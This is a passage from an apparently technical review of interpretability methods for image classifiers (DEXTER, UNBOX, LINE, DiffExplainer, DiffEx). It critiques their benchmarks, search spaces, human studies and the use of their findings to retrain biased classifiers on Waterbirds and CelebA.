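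UNBOX does well for a method that receives only probabilities, but a high score isn't always the right result. Half of the 30 classes are in the test because annotators labelled all five of their main neurons spurious. If a classifier recognises snorkels by the sea around them, the faithful answer is "water" or "waves", but "snorkel" would score higher.

*UNBOX* acknowledges this and suggests that some low scores may reveal real bias in the classifier. But then a low score can mean either that the method failed or that it succeeded, and we can't tell which from the table. Separate averages for the 15 core and 15 spurious classes would be easier to interpret, because the class name is a reasonable target for the core ones. This division is approximate, since the annotators examined Robust ResNet-50 and *UNBOX* explained two other classifiers.

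The training captions allow for context, so "water" can count as correct for "snorkel". But they describe what the photographs contain, not which parts the classifier uses. In the invented example, "flower" would match the captions equally well for the classifier that ignores flowers and for the one that uses only flowers.

The validation photographs have the same weakness, and they also favour two rival methods, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which used those photographs to choose their words. UNBOX and DEXTER did not. CLIP-Dissect's score of 0.85 is even higher than the 0.76 for keywords from the training captions.

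### From generated pictures to photographs

The AUC that Zaigrajew and colleagues reported for LINE's neuron labels comes from CoSy, a benchmark that Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024. CoSy also reports the mean activation difference between generated pictures of a label and ordinary photographs:

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\mu(A_{\text{label}})-\mu(A_{\text{photo}})}{\sigma(A_{\text{photo}})}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. On average, pictures of LINE's labels activated the neurons 3.71 standard deviations more than a typical photograph did, compared with 2.74 for CLIP-Dissect.

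Because CoSy compares generated pictures with photographs, part of the difference could come from their style. If a neuron responded to the smooth, evenly lit look of generated pictures, almost any label would get a high score. Style can't be the whole explanation, because some labels score low. For one neuron in DINOv3, "cocker spaniel" had an AUC of 0.99 and a label for ducks and geese had 0.41. Adding generated pictures of unrelated objects to the control set would show how much style contributes.

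The correlations on photographs are much weaker evidence. LINE's average correlation is 0.047 (the published table lists it as 0.47 in units of a tenth). Squaring this gives about 0.002, so a straight-line prediction from the label would account for roughly 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. LINE's best average for any network, 0.081, corresponds to about 0.7%.

A correct label can still have a low correlation, because most photographs don't contain the labelled object and SigLIP's similarity scores for them vary for reasons unrelated to the neuron. But correlations this small make it hard to accept Zaigrajew and colleagues' claim that the labels fit the full range of a neuron's activations, not only the highest ones. The results better support the narrower claim that LINE finds things that strongly activate a neuron and that its labels predict activations on photographs about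 as well as rival methods' labels do.

They acknowledge that neither of CoSy's measures passes all the sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2025, and that a neuron's CoSy score is a poor predictor of its correlation.

To measure how much LINE gains from sharing CoSy's generator, they ran LINE with FLUX.1-dev and left CoSy unchanged.

| Generator used by LINE | AUC | MAD | Correlation on photographs |
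|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |

The CoSy scores fell slightly, so sharing a generator gives LINE an advantage. The advantage is small, since the best rival's AUC was 0.84 and the correlation barely changed. This test is better evidence about the generator's influence than DEXTER's misleading first word, because it changes the generator itself. A count of how many neurons received the same label from both generators would make the evidence stronger, because two sets of labels can have equal average scores and still disagree about most neurons.

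### Removing the labelled object from a photograph

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by editing real photographs. They chose neurons in a scene-recognition ResNet-50 and photographs that strongly activated them, then prompted Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, to remove the labelled object and change nothing else. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered its neuron's activation.

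Editing a real photograph addresses the question better than testing on generated scenes. The scenery comes from a camera, so it can't be a product of the generator's biases, and the edit changes the proposed cause directly. Augustin and colleagues used a similar method to make a classifier label a fireboat "great white shark" by changing the water.

But the editor is also a generative model, and it sometimes left the object in place, as in several pictures for one neuron, or changed unrelated parts of the scene. For another neuron, removing the object raised the activation in one of six photographs. Editing also sometimes changed the picture's resolution, which seemed to lower activations by itself. A drop in activation could therefore be due to the new resolution rather than the missing object.

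Zaigrajew and colleagues inspected the pictures by hand and gave examples instead of an overall success rate. They don't describe removing a different object of similar size from the same photographs, which would show how much of the drop comes from editing in general. Comparing pictures at the same resolution would remove any effect of differences in resolution.

### Picture quality is a different question

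Carnemolla and colleagues also compare methods with CLIP-IQA, an automatic measure of image quality that uses CLIP to estimate the probability that a picture matches the text "Good photo." rather than "Bad photo." Their semantic version adds the class name to both texts.

| Method | CLIP-IQA | Semantic CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues (2015) | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
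| Nguyen and colleagues (2016) | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEXTER | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The target network plays no part in calculating DEXTER's scores, which the paper interprets as evidence of more meaningful explanations. Replacing the network with one that relies on completely different features would leave the score of every existing picture unchanged, so the scores can't show that a picture is faithful to the network. A modern generator could also score well without any search, by generating an attractive photograph of each class.

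Adding the class name doesn't solve this, because it appears in both texts. A sharp photograph of a flower with no bee in it could still be closer to "Good photo of a bee" than to "Bad photo of a bee". If the score did reward the presence of a bee, it would penalise a faithful picture from a classifier that had learned only flowers.

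## How much detail and control does each search space allow?

A search over prompts may determine very little of the detail in a sharp picture of a flower. The generator supplies the rest. How much detail a search can control depends on how many numbers or words it can change.

### Counting what a search can set

Many ImageNet classifiers take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values. A soft token in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768. Words are choices from a list, so it is easier to compare all the search spaces in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Choosing six words from BERT's 30,522 entries takes

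$$6\log_2 30{,}522 \approx 89 \text{ bits}$$

| What the search sets | Size | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 150,528 values | 1,204,224 (8 bits per value) |
| One soft token | 768 numbers | 12,288 (16 bits per number) |
| Six words | 6 choices from 30,522 | about 89 |
| One word | 1 choice from 30,522 | about 15 |

The 89 bits in a six-word prompt allow about 8 × 10²⁶ prompts. If the starting noise is fixed, the search can't reach more pictures than that, and most of the prompts would be nonsense. If two neurons differed only in the exact spacing of the stripes they respond to, a search over pixels could show the difference, but a search over six-word prompts probably couldn't.

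The limit doesn't measure how much a reader learns. People learn nothing from an image of static, even though it sets all 150,528 values, but they learn a lot from the 15-bit word "flower" because they already know what flowers look like. The generator has learned this too, so it can add petals and a stem that the search never specified. Many of these details depend on the starting noise, an array of 16,384 numbers that DiffExplainer and DEXTER set at random. Generating more pictures from fresh noise helps to identify which details these are. If the petals vary between yellow and purple, the prompt didn't fix their colour. If they are always yellow, the cause could be either the prompt or the generator's training.

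Having more adjustable values doesn't always allow more varied pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers. DiG-IN adjusts two encoded prompts separately in each of at least 20 rounds. With encodings of that size, it would adjust more than 2.3 million numbers, about 16 times the number of values in the classifier's input image. Yet DiG-IN couldn't make the generator draw a Clumber spaniel.

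A smaller search space can give more recognisable results. Pennisi and colleagues asked 100 graduate students to rate how closely pictures resembled the highlighted parts of photographs. DiffExplainer's pictures averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for images made by altering pixels to excite the same neurons.

### What people recognised in the pictures

The counts suggest that a soft prompt should preserve more visual detail than a word. Carnemolla and colleagues compared the two in a study of 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant judged 15 pictures, each generated by either DiffExplainer or DEXTER to excite one neuron of Robust ResNet-50. Beside each picture was a photograph from Salient ImageNet, with the region that excited the same neuron marked in red. DEXTER used one word per neuron here, not six, so the study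 compares soft prompts with about 15 bits of text.

Participants had to say how the red area was similar to the generated picture. They chose one of eight answers: shape, colour, texture, material, meaning (as with a book and a newspaper), context, several elements, or none. They then had to explain their choice in writing.

DiffExplainer's pictures did better on shape, texture and colour, which Carnemolla and colleagues call perceptual features. DEXTER's did better on context and meaning, which they call conceptual features, and fewer people saw no similarity at all. The difference between the two methods' mixes of answers was significant in a chi-square test (χ² = 15.36, p = 0.032). If both methods produced the same mix, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time.

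In the follow-up analysis, the difference comes mainly from the conceptual answers and "none", so the evidence that soft prompts are better for perceptual features is weaker than the evidence that words are better for conceptual ones. The grouping also favours the conceptual side because it counts "several elements" as conceptual. Someone who noticed the same shape and the same colour would choose that answer, although both are perceptual. The test also assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful because each person gave 15.

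The style of the pictures could also explain the result. Carnemolla and colleagues say that DiffExplainer's images often turn into abstract patterns. A viewer can match an abstract pattern to a photograph by colour or texture, but can hardly use context. The answers may therefore reflect how realistic the pictures looked rather than how much each search space can express.

The question also did not cover how strong the similarity was, or whether the network uses the shared feature. A red area over a ski slope covers something white, grainy and associated with winter. A picture of a ski lodge would share the winter context even if the neuron responded only to white. To find out which property matters, one could recolour the generated picture or replace its texture, then measure the neuron's activation again.

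### Directing the search with fixed words

Researchers often want to know about one kind of feature, such as shape. In pixel space, they can add terms to the objective, as they do to make several images differ or to excite two neurons together. ADAPT's objective for two latents does something similar with text. A prompt also allows simpler control, because part of it can be ordinary language.

Pennisi and colleagues placed the words "A texture of" or "A shape of" before DiffExplainer's learnable part. With one learnable token $t_1$, the prompt is

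$$t=[\text{start},\ \text{a},\ \text{shape},\ \text{of},\ t_1,\ \text{end}]$$

The search changes only $t_1$. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the fixed words before $t_1$ affect its encoding. For the bee output, the search might find the specks on a petal with "A texture of" and the outline of a daisy with "A shape of".

Pennisi and colleagues support this use with example pictures, but they don't test whether the generated images match the fixed words. The objective measures only the class score, so the search can keep a token that makes the generator draw a whole daisy after "A texture of", as long as the daisy scores well. This could well happen if the token ends up far from any real word, since Gal and colleagues' generator followed the rest of the sentence poorly in such cases.

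Generating pictures from the same noise with and without the fixed words would show whether these words have any effect. People who don't know the prompt could then say whether each picture shows a texture, a shape or a complete object.

Even a generator that follows the prompt can't draw a shape without giving it some colour and texture, so a high score from an "A shape of" prompt is weak evidence that the classifier uses shape. To test this, one could fill the object with solid black, leaving only its outline, and check whether the classifier still recognises the class. To test for texture, one could cut the image into small squares and shuffle them, which would destroy the outline but leave most of the texture intact.

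One can change DEXTER's fixed sentence in the same way. The words DEXTER finds may combine with the rest of a sentence more reliably than a free embedding does, because the generator learned from captions made of real words. The same tests could check whether "A texture of" works better with these words.

### Ranking attributes from coarse to fine

DiffEx, the method in *Explaining in Diffusion*, offers a different kind of control. The user chooses a domain, such as faces or birds, and DiffEx tests a list of named attributes on existing images:

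1. GPT-4 receives a few images from the domain and writes a hierarchy of attributes. For faces, "mouth features" includes "beard", which includes the Balbo beard and other styles.
2. An image-editing tool called LEDITS++ applies one of the broad attributes to each of $N$ images.
3. The classifier scores the edited images. If $g(x_i,s)$ is image $i$ with attribute $s$ applied and $C$ is the classifier's score, the attribute's score is
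$$f(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(g(x_i,s)\big)$$
4. DiffEx keeps a fixed number of the best attributes, provided that they score above a threshold. It then tests their subtypes, keeps those that score higher than the broader attribute, and repeats the process one level down.

This procedure, a form of beam search, avoids testing every attribute and every combination, but it can miss a subtype with a strong effect. For example, if "mouth features" has too little effect to pass the first round, DiffEx never tests the Balbo beard.

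When it does reach the finer levels, DiffEx can distinguish features that a single word would group together. For example, an age classifier rated a face as older with a Balbo beard than with a full beard. DiffEx also tests combinations of changes. Changing the lip colour or the eye makeup alone hardly affected the age score, but changing both made the classifier rate the person as much younger. Adding a collar made a classifier of cats and dogs more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because more of the dogs in the training photographs wore collars.

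The table shows the two largest and two smallest effects among the top ten attributes for four classifiers. Each number is the average difference between the classifier's scores for the edited and unedited images.

| Classifier | Largest effects | Smallest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Age, from faces | Eyebrows 0.74, makeup 0.50 | Facewear 0.11, hair 0.10 |
| Bird species | Upperparts colour 0.55, head colour 0.55 | Crest 0.13, feather texture 0.04 |
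| Leaf health | Base colour 0.97, vein colour 0.91 | Discoloration 0.04, orientation 0.03 |
| Retinal disease | Glaucoma 0.43, subretinal haemorrhage 0.42 | Optic disc haemorrhage 0.05, cataract 0.04 |

In the leaf results, "base colour" has an effect of 0.97 and "discoloration" has an effect of 0.04, although both describe a change in the leaf's colour. The editing tool probably made a large change for the first phrase and a small one for the second. The scores therefore measure the effects of particular edits, and another editing tool might produce a different ranking.

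The same problem affects texture, which scored only 0.04 for feathers and 0.07 for leaves. These classifiers may ignore texture, or the editing tool may have hardly changed it. Carnemolla and colleagues cite earlier research in which ImageNet classifiers relied heavily on background textures, which is a reason to check the low scores. Measuring how much each edit changed the image would help distinguish the two explanations.

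An edit can also change more than the intended attribute. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, 50 participants rated edited images from 1 to 5. The average ratings for how well the images showed the intended change were 3.39 for birds and 3.66 for faces. The averages for leaving everything else unchanged were lower, at 3.16 and 3.20. These are only slightly above the middle of the scale, so part of an attribute's measured effect could come from unintended changes, although the paper treats the ratings as a success.

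A second study, with 35 participants, compared DiffEx with Grad-CAM and StylEx on images of birds. Grad-CAM marks the regions that influenced a prediction. StylEx trains a separate image generator for each classifier and finds attributes that people must name themselves. Participants saw an original image, an edited one and the method's explanation, then chose which of four attributes had changed. They were right 53% of the time with Grad-CAM, 76.5% with StylEx and 88.4% with DiffEx. However, only the DiffEx participants saw the name of the attribute along with the images, so their higher score may be mostly due to reading the label.

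*Explaining in Diffusion* also reports that DiffEx found more attributes than StylEx. For birds, it lists ten from DiffEx and six from StylEx. A longer list gives the user more to examine and more control, for example to compare a beard with a Balbo beard. But GPT-4 proposed the attributes without access to the classifier, so the number of attributes is weak evidence of how faithful the explanations are.

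### Do words fail for edges and textures?

Words might work poorly for explaining neurons in a classifier's early layers, which mostly respond to colours, edges and textures. LINE seems especially at risk because the ImageNet class names on its starting scoreboard refer to objects and animals.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE and three rival methods on layers from the shallowest to the deepest in five networks, with up to 100 neurons per layer. LINE was the only method whose average AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer. Describe-and-Dissect did consistently worse than LINE, even though it crops images, which should help with small features. CLIP-Dissect chose from the 20,000 most common English words, so a larger vocabulary alone doesn't explain LINE's lead. LINE's language model can also propose words for patterns, and one worked example in its instructions ends with "polka dots".

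So words can produce pictures that activate early neurons, but the labels may not name the right features. If a neuron responds to stripes, pictures of zebras will get a high AUC, but "zebra" would be a poor explanation because the neuron would respond just as well to a striped shirt.

LINE's records for later layers give some idea of the problem. When its best labels for a neuron were unrelated objects, the language model sometimes proposed a visual property they shared. The table shows three such cases, with the average activation for each label.

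| Network | Best label | Second label | Proposed common property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | French horn (2.66) | Safety pin (2.57) | Curved shape (0.28) |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Peacock (3.32) | Bottlecap (3.03) | Iridescence (0.88) |
| ResNet-18, trained on scenes | Monitor (2.47) | Louver (2.24) | Grid pattern (0.71) |

In all three cases the property scored far below the objects. The language model may have guessed wrong, and the neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The word may also be too vague for the generator. A French horn and a safety pin have particular curves, made of thin metal, but a "realistic photo of a curved shape" could show almost anything, so the image may lack those details. A longer phrase such as "a thin loop of shiny metal" would be worth testing, though LINE limits its labels to three words.

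Some simple properties have adequate names. For one neuron in a scene-recognition ResNet-50, LINE chose the label "rapeseed", a plant grown in bright yellow fields, which had an AUC of 0.99. CLIP-Dissect chose "green", which had an AUC of 0.94, so a plain colour word was almost as good at producing pictures that activated the neuron. Testing plain coloured squares would show whether the plant matters to the neuron.

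For the very first layer, neither words nor a search is necessary. In a standard ResNet, each filter there computes a weighted sum over a patch of 7 by 7 colour pixels:

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{147} w_i x_i$$

Among all patches $x$ with the same overall contrast, the one proportional to the weights $w$ gives the largest sum. A researcher can therefore see the preferred edge by displaying the 147 weights as a small picture. The phrase "a diagonal edge" leaves out the edge's exact angle, width and colours, and a generator wouldn't place such an edge at an exact pixel position anyway.

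A few later features are also hard to put into words. For one neuron that Salient ImageNet associates with "bathing cap", DEXTER's label was "population" and LINE's was "graduation attire". LINE's pictures activated this neuron relatively weakly, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute to a starting list that had nothing related to the feature and to the difficulty of describing it.

### Matching the search to the question

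Words are a good place to start when testing whether the bee output depends on insects or flowers, because the difference is easy to name and anyone can repeat the test with new pictures. If the user already has photographs and a list of features that might matter, such as petals, stripes and leaves, editing the photographs as DiffEx does will also show how much each feature changes the score.

Soft prompts are more useful if "flower" is too coarse. A researcher could start from the embedding of "flower", optimise it, and compare the activation before and after. A large increase would suggest that the word left something out. The pictures might then show a particular kind of flower, and the researcher could try to describe it in a longer phrase. If that phrase produced the same increase, the embedding would no longer be necessary. If no phrase did, the increase could come from a feature without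 a name or from visual noise, and the pictures alone may not show which.

Searching over pixels is best for questions about exact angle, spacing, scale or fine texture, particularly in early layers. It can also find patterns that no text-to-image model would draw. To check that such a pattern matters, a researcher can paste it onto an ordinary photograph and compare the activation with that from a scrambled version of the pattern pasted onto the same photograph.

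## Do these explanations help people predict or repair a network?

Pasting a pattern onto a photograph shows whether the pattern matters to the network, but not whether an explanation helps the person reading it. Researchers have asked people whether they like an explanation, whether a picture resembles something, and to predict what the network will do with a new image.

Different tests of an explanation can disagree. Suppose a classifier's bee output responds only to flowers, and someone explains it with a sharp picture of a bee. People may like the picture and agree that it resembles the training photographs, but they will then wrongly expect the classifier to recognise a bee on a kitchen table. Of these three tests, only checking people's predictions shows that the explanation is bad.

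### What people can judge by looking

Most human studies of prompt-based explanations have collected opinions. For example, DEXTER's bias reports received an average rating of 4.01 out of 5, which measured how well the reports agreed with facts the raters already had.

The 100 graduate students in the study by Pennisi and colleagues judged how closely pictures resembled highlighted parts of photographs. DiffExplainer scored statistically significantly higher than feature attack, the rival pixel method (3.08 against 2.40 out of 5, t = 10.32), but 3.08 is close to the middle of the scale.

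DiffExplainer had an advantage here because its generator produces clean pictures. A clean picture of rocks looks more like photographed rocks than a distorted one does, even if both activate the neuron equally. A student could also give a high rating without learning what the neuron detects. For example, if the neuron responds to the colour grey, a picture of rocks will still resemble the highlighted rocks.

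The same students then described what the pictures for each class and its five main neurons contained. For most classes that Salient ImageNet treats as biased, the neuron pictures mainly showed context. For unbiased classes, they usually showed the whole object, and sometimes texture or context. These descriptions are more useful than the ratings, because a student who finds only rocks in the "marmot" pictures could guess that the classifier will label a bare hillside "marmot". Pennisi and colleagues don't report asking the students for such guesses.

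*UNBOX* lists human validation among its contributions and claims that this validation showed the recovered words to be accurate and meaningful. But the paper reports no participants, task or scores, so the claim adds no evidence.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE's pictures with DiffExplainer's and DEXTER's for six ImageNet classes. They concluded that LINE's were easier to interpret and free of the visual artefacts common in DiffExplainer's. As evidence, they show the pictures side by side with the activation for each, so readers have to judge interpretability for themselves.

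The labels from the same comparison show why looking isn't enough. LINE returned "car mirror" for three of the five main neurons of "seat belt", while DEXTER returned "field", "railway" and "park" for the same three. Both answers are plausible, since a photograph taken inside a car may include a mirror and a view through the window, but they lead to different predictions. The neurons should respond to a car mirror in a dark garage if the mirror matters, and to a park with no car in sight if the view matters.

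### Predicting which photograph excites a neuron

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, directly tested whether people could predict how channels in GoogLeNet respond to images. A channel is the set of one filter's responses across an image. In each trial, a participant saw some reference images that excited one channel strongly and some that excited it weakly, along with two new photographs. One of the new photographs excited the channel strongly and the other hardly at all. The participant had to pick the strong one, and then saw the correct answer.

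The experiment had three conditions, which used synthetic reference images made by the pixel method from *Feature Visualization*, photographs from ImageNet, or no reference images. Ten people took part. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | Close to chance (50%) |
| Synthetic | 82% ± 4 |
| Photographs | 92% ± 2 |

The synthetic images helped a lot, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. People were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

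Guessing makes these scores look closer together than they are. Suppose that a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and tosses a coin in the rest. The accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2a-1$$

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 82% corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials, and 92% corresponds to 84%. This correction is rough because participants also have hunches.

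A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. When people saw only one image that strongly excites the channel, as in many papers, accuracy was 65% ± 5 for synthetic images and 73% ± 4 for photographs. By the same formula, people knew the answer in 30% of trials with synthetic images and 46% with photographs. Accuracy tended to improve when people saw nine images instead of one, and when they also saw images that excite the channel weakly. The improvement was largest for photographs.

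Borowski and colleagues also found that people who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't (p = 0.44). Channels that the *Feature Visualization* team had chosen as especially interpretable gave only slightly higher accuracy than random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Photographs gave higher accuracy than synthetic images in most layers. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, even though the images helped them to predict, which is a reason to measure predictions rather than rely on impressions.

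### Why photographs had an advantage

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy to find out how much the images could help at best. They chose the two new photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations. Choosing between photographs with moderately different activations would be harder, so 82% is probably close to an upper limit for these synthetic images.

The task also suits photographs because the reference and test photographs came from the same collection. Suppose a channel responds to flowers, and its strongest photographs all show bees on flowers. If one test photograph also shows a bee on a flower and the other shows a street, anybody can get the right answer by matching the bees, without knowing whether the channel responds to the insect, the petals or both.

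This would change with a pair that separates the two features, such as a bee on bare paper and a flower with no bee. The reference photographs give no reason to prefer either, but a synthetic image that shows only petals points correctly to the flower. Constructed images should therefore help most in cases that are rare in ordinary photographs, which are the ones an auditor is looking for. The experiment didn't concentrate on such cases. It shows that synthetic images are worse than photographs for predicting responses to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't undermine the argument that a constructed image can separate a cause from the things that appear with it.

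The synthetic images also came from a 2017 method. Images from a text-to-image generator look more like photographs, which might make them easier to match, but also more misleading if people match details that the generator added and the network ignores.

### The same test for words and generated pictures

The two-photograph task could test DEXTER's words or DiffExplainer's pictures with few changes. One group of participants would see the words, another would see the generated pictures, and a third would see the photographs that activate the output most.

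A fourth group should get only the class name, because someone who knows only that an output is called "bee" can predict its response to most photographs. GoogLeNet's channels, by contrast, have no names, so people without reference images had no information about them and scored close to 50%.

The result would therefore depend on the choice of photographs. For example, a test might use 100 pairs and a "bee" classifier that responds only to flowers. In 90 pairs, a bee on a flower appears beside a street, and in the other ten, a bee on a table appears beside a flower with no bee. People who rely on the class name would get 90% right and people with a perfect explanation would get 100%, so the explanation would seem to add little. On the ten misleading pairs alone, the scores would be 0% and 100%. It would be fairer to score the two kinds of pair separately, because an explanation that helps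 with the misleading pairs could also make people worse at the ordinary ones.

### Sorting training photographs by words

People can also use an explanation to decide how to fix a classifier. The usual test datasets are Waterbirds and CelebA. A classifier trained on either in the ordinary way does badly on a small group of images, which researchers call a slice, such as landbirds over water in Waterbirds or men with blond hair in CelebA. If researchers know which training images belong to the slice, they can retrain the classifier and give those images more weight.

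Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words to find these images, with a sorting method from earlier work called Bias-to-Text (B2T). They started from the four words that DEXTER had found for each class, such as "woods" for landbirds and "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. CLIP's text encoder turns each word into a vector, and the average of the four vectors represents the class:

$$\bar t_c=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} t_{c,i}$$

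CLIP's image encoder turns each training photograph into a vector too, and the program compares it with both averages. Suppose a photograph of a landbird has a similarity of 0.21 to the average for the landbird words and 0.26 to the average for the waterbird words. The photograph matches words like "lake" better than words like "woods", so the program puts it in the group "landbird on water". Doing this for every photograph produces four groups, one for each combination of bird and background.

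For CelebA, DEXTER's words for the blond class were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". "Person" and "head" fit every photograph, so the sorting must depend mostly on "woman" and "girl". Carnemolla and colleagues left the list for the other class empty, as the B2T researchers had done. The comparison above needs two lists, so the sorting must have worked somewhat differently here, perhaps with a cut-off for similarity.

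The choice of words affects how well the sorting works. Carnemolla and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 when the sorting is perfect. DEXTER's words, each from a separate run, scored 0.99 for one class and 0.76 for the other. The second score fell to 0.66 or 0.67 when they used the five or ten words that a single run had sampled most often. B2T's words, which come from captions of misclassified photographs, scored 0.99 and 0.75.

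To find words for this task, UNBOX starts its search from "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity" instead of a random object. Whenever the classifier is confident about a generated picture, a vision-language model describes it in five short phrases, and UNBOX ranks the phrases by how often they occur. The results included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Like DEXTER's captions, these phrases may include things the generator tends to add, such as branches in pictures of birds.

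### Retraining for the worst group

After the sorting, both teams trained a new classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Ordinary training lowers the average error over all photographs. DRO lowers the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{(x,y)\in g}\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $g$ for a group of $n_g$ photographs, and $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ for the loss on photograph $x$ with correct class $y$. Suppose 950 waterbirds appear over water and 50 over land. A classifier that recognises only water misclassifies all 50 waterbirds over land. Ordinary training gives these errors little weight because they affect only 5% of the waterbirds, but DRO concentrates on them because they affect every photograph in their group.

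The table gives accuracy on the worst group, then average accuracy, in per cent. LADDER, another method that needs data, uses a language model to suggest possible biases from the classifier's low-confidence predictions.

| Method | CelebA (worst / average) | Waterbirds (worst / average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7 / 94.9 | 62.6 / 97.3 |
| DRO with the true groups | 90.0 / 93.3 | 89.9 / 91.5 |
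| DRO with B2T's words | 90.4 / 93.2 | 90.7 / 92.1 |
| LADDER | 89.2 / 89.8 | 92.4 / 93.1 |
| DRO with DEXTER's words | 91.3 / 91.7 | 90.5 / 92.0 |
| DRO with UNBOX's words | 90.0 / 90.9 | 88.6 / 91.0 |

Repairing the classifier with DEXTER's words raises accuracy on the worst group by about 44 points on CelebA and 28 on Waterbirds, but lowers average accuracy by 3.2 and 5.3 points. One would expect this drop if the classifier can no longer rely on a background that usually matches the right answer. Pennisi and colleagues argue that context can be legitimate evidence when a classifier uses it alongside the object, so whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier.

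The differences between the methods that sort or diagnose with language are small. DEXTER leads on CelebA and LADDER leads on Waterbirds. On CelebA, DEXTER's words also beat the true groups by 1.3 points, but this is within the 1.5-point margin on the true groups' result. Sorting with an F1 score of 0.76 for one class was apparently good enough to match perfect sorting. DRO therefore seems to tolerate a fair number of sorting mistakes, so the final accuracy only roughly measures how good the words are.

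### Who could use the repair

DEXTER and UNBOX find their words without any photographs, and the published comparisons mark both as needing no data. However, the repair does need data, because sorting requires the training photographs and their class labels. It also requires a classifier that can be retrained. An outside auditor with access only to the class probabilities that UNBOX uses could not carry out the repair.

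Someone who has the training photographs can also use B2T or LADDER, which produced similar results. The main practical advantage of DEXTER and UNBOX is that someone other than the owner can audit the network without seeing the data. An auditor could find "lake" and "harbor" and send the words to the owner, who could then check the photographs and retrain the network.

Researchers also already knew about the biases in both benchmarks, which makes the diagnosis easier than usual. Anyone familiar with Waterbirds could write "land" and "water" without running a search. Putting those two words through the same sorting and retraining would show how much DEXTER's search adds. If the guessed words did equally well, the benchmark would show that DEXTER can rediscover a known bias, which is worthwhile, but not that its words describe the classifier better than an obvious guess.

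A repair is also harder to measure when the bias is unknown. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is easy to compute because every test photograph has a label for its background. If a search suggested that a classifier's "snorkel" output depends on the sea, the classifier's owner would first have to collect photographs of snorkels on dry land. Carnemolla and colleagues suggest using DEXTER's findings to guide such data collection when several classifiers show the same bias. The new photographs would also test the explanation before anyone retrained the classifier, because a classifier that recognises the snorkels on land doesn't depend on the sea.

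People play almost no part in the repair experiments. A program passes the words to CLIP, averages their vectors and sorts the photographs, so accuracy can rise without anyone understanding a word like "harbor". An unreadable soft prompt might work equally well if its vector separated land from water. To test whether readable explanations help people repair a classifier, researchers could give one group of engineers DEXTER's words and another a set of misclassified photographs, allow both groups the same time and data, and compare how well their repaired classifiers handle a bias that neither group knew about in advance.
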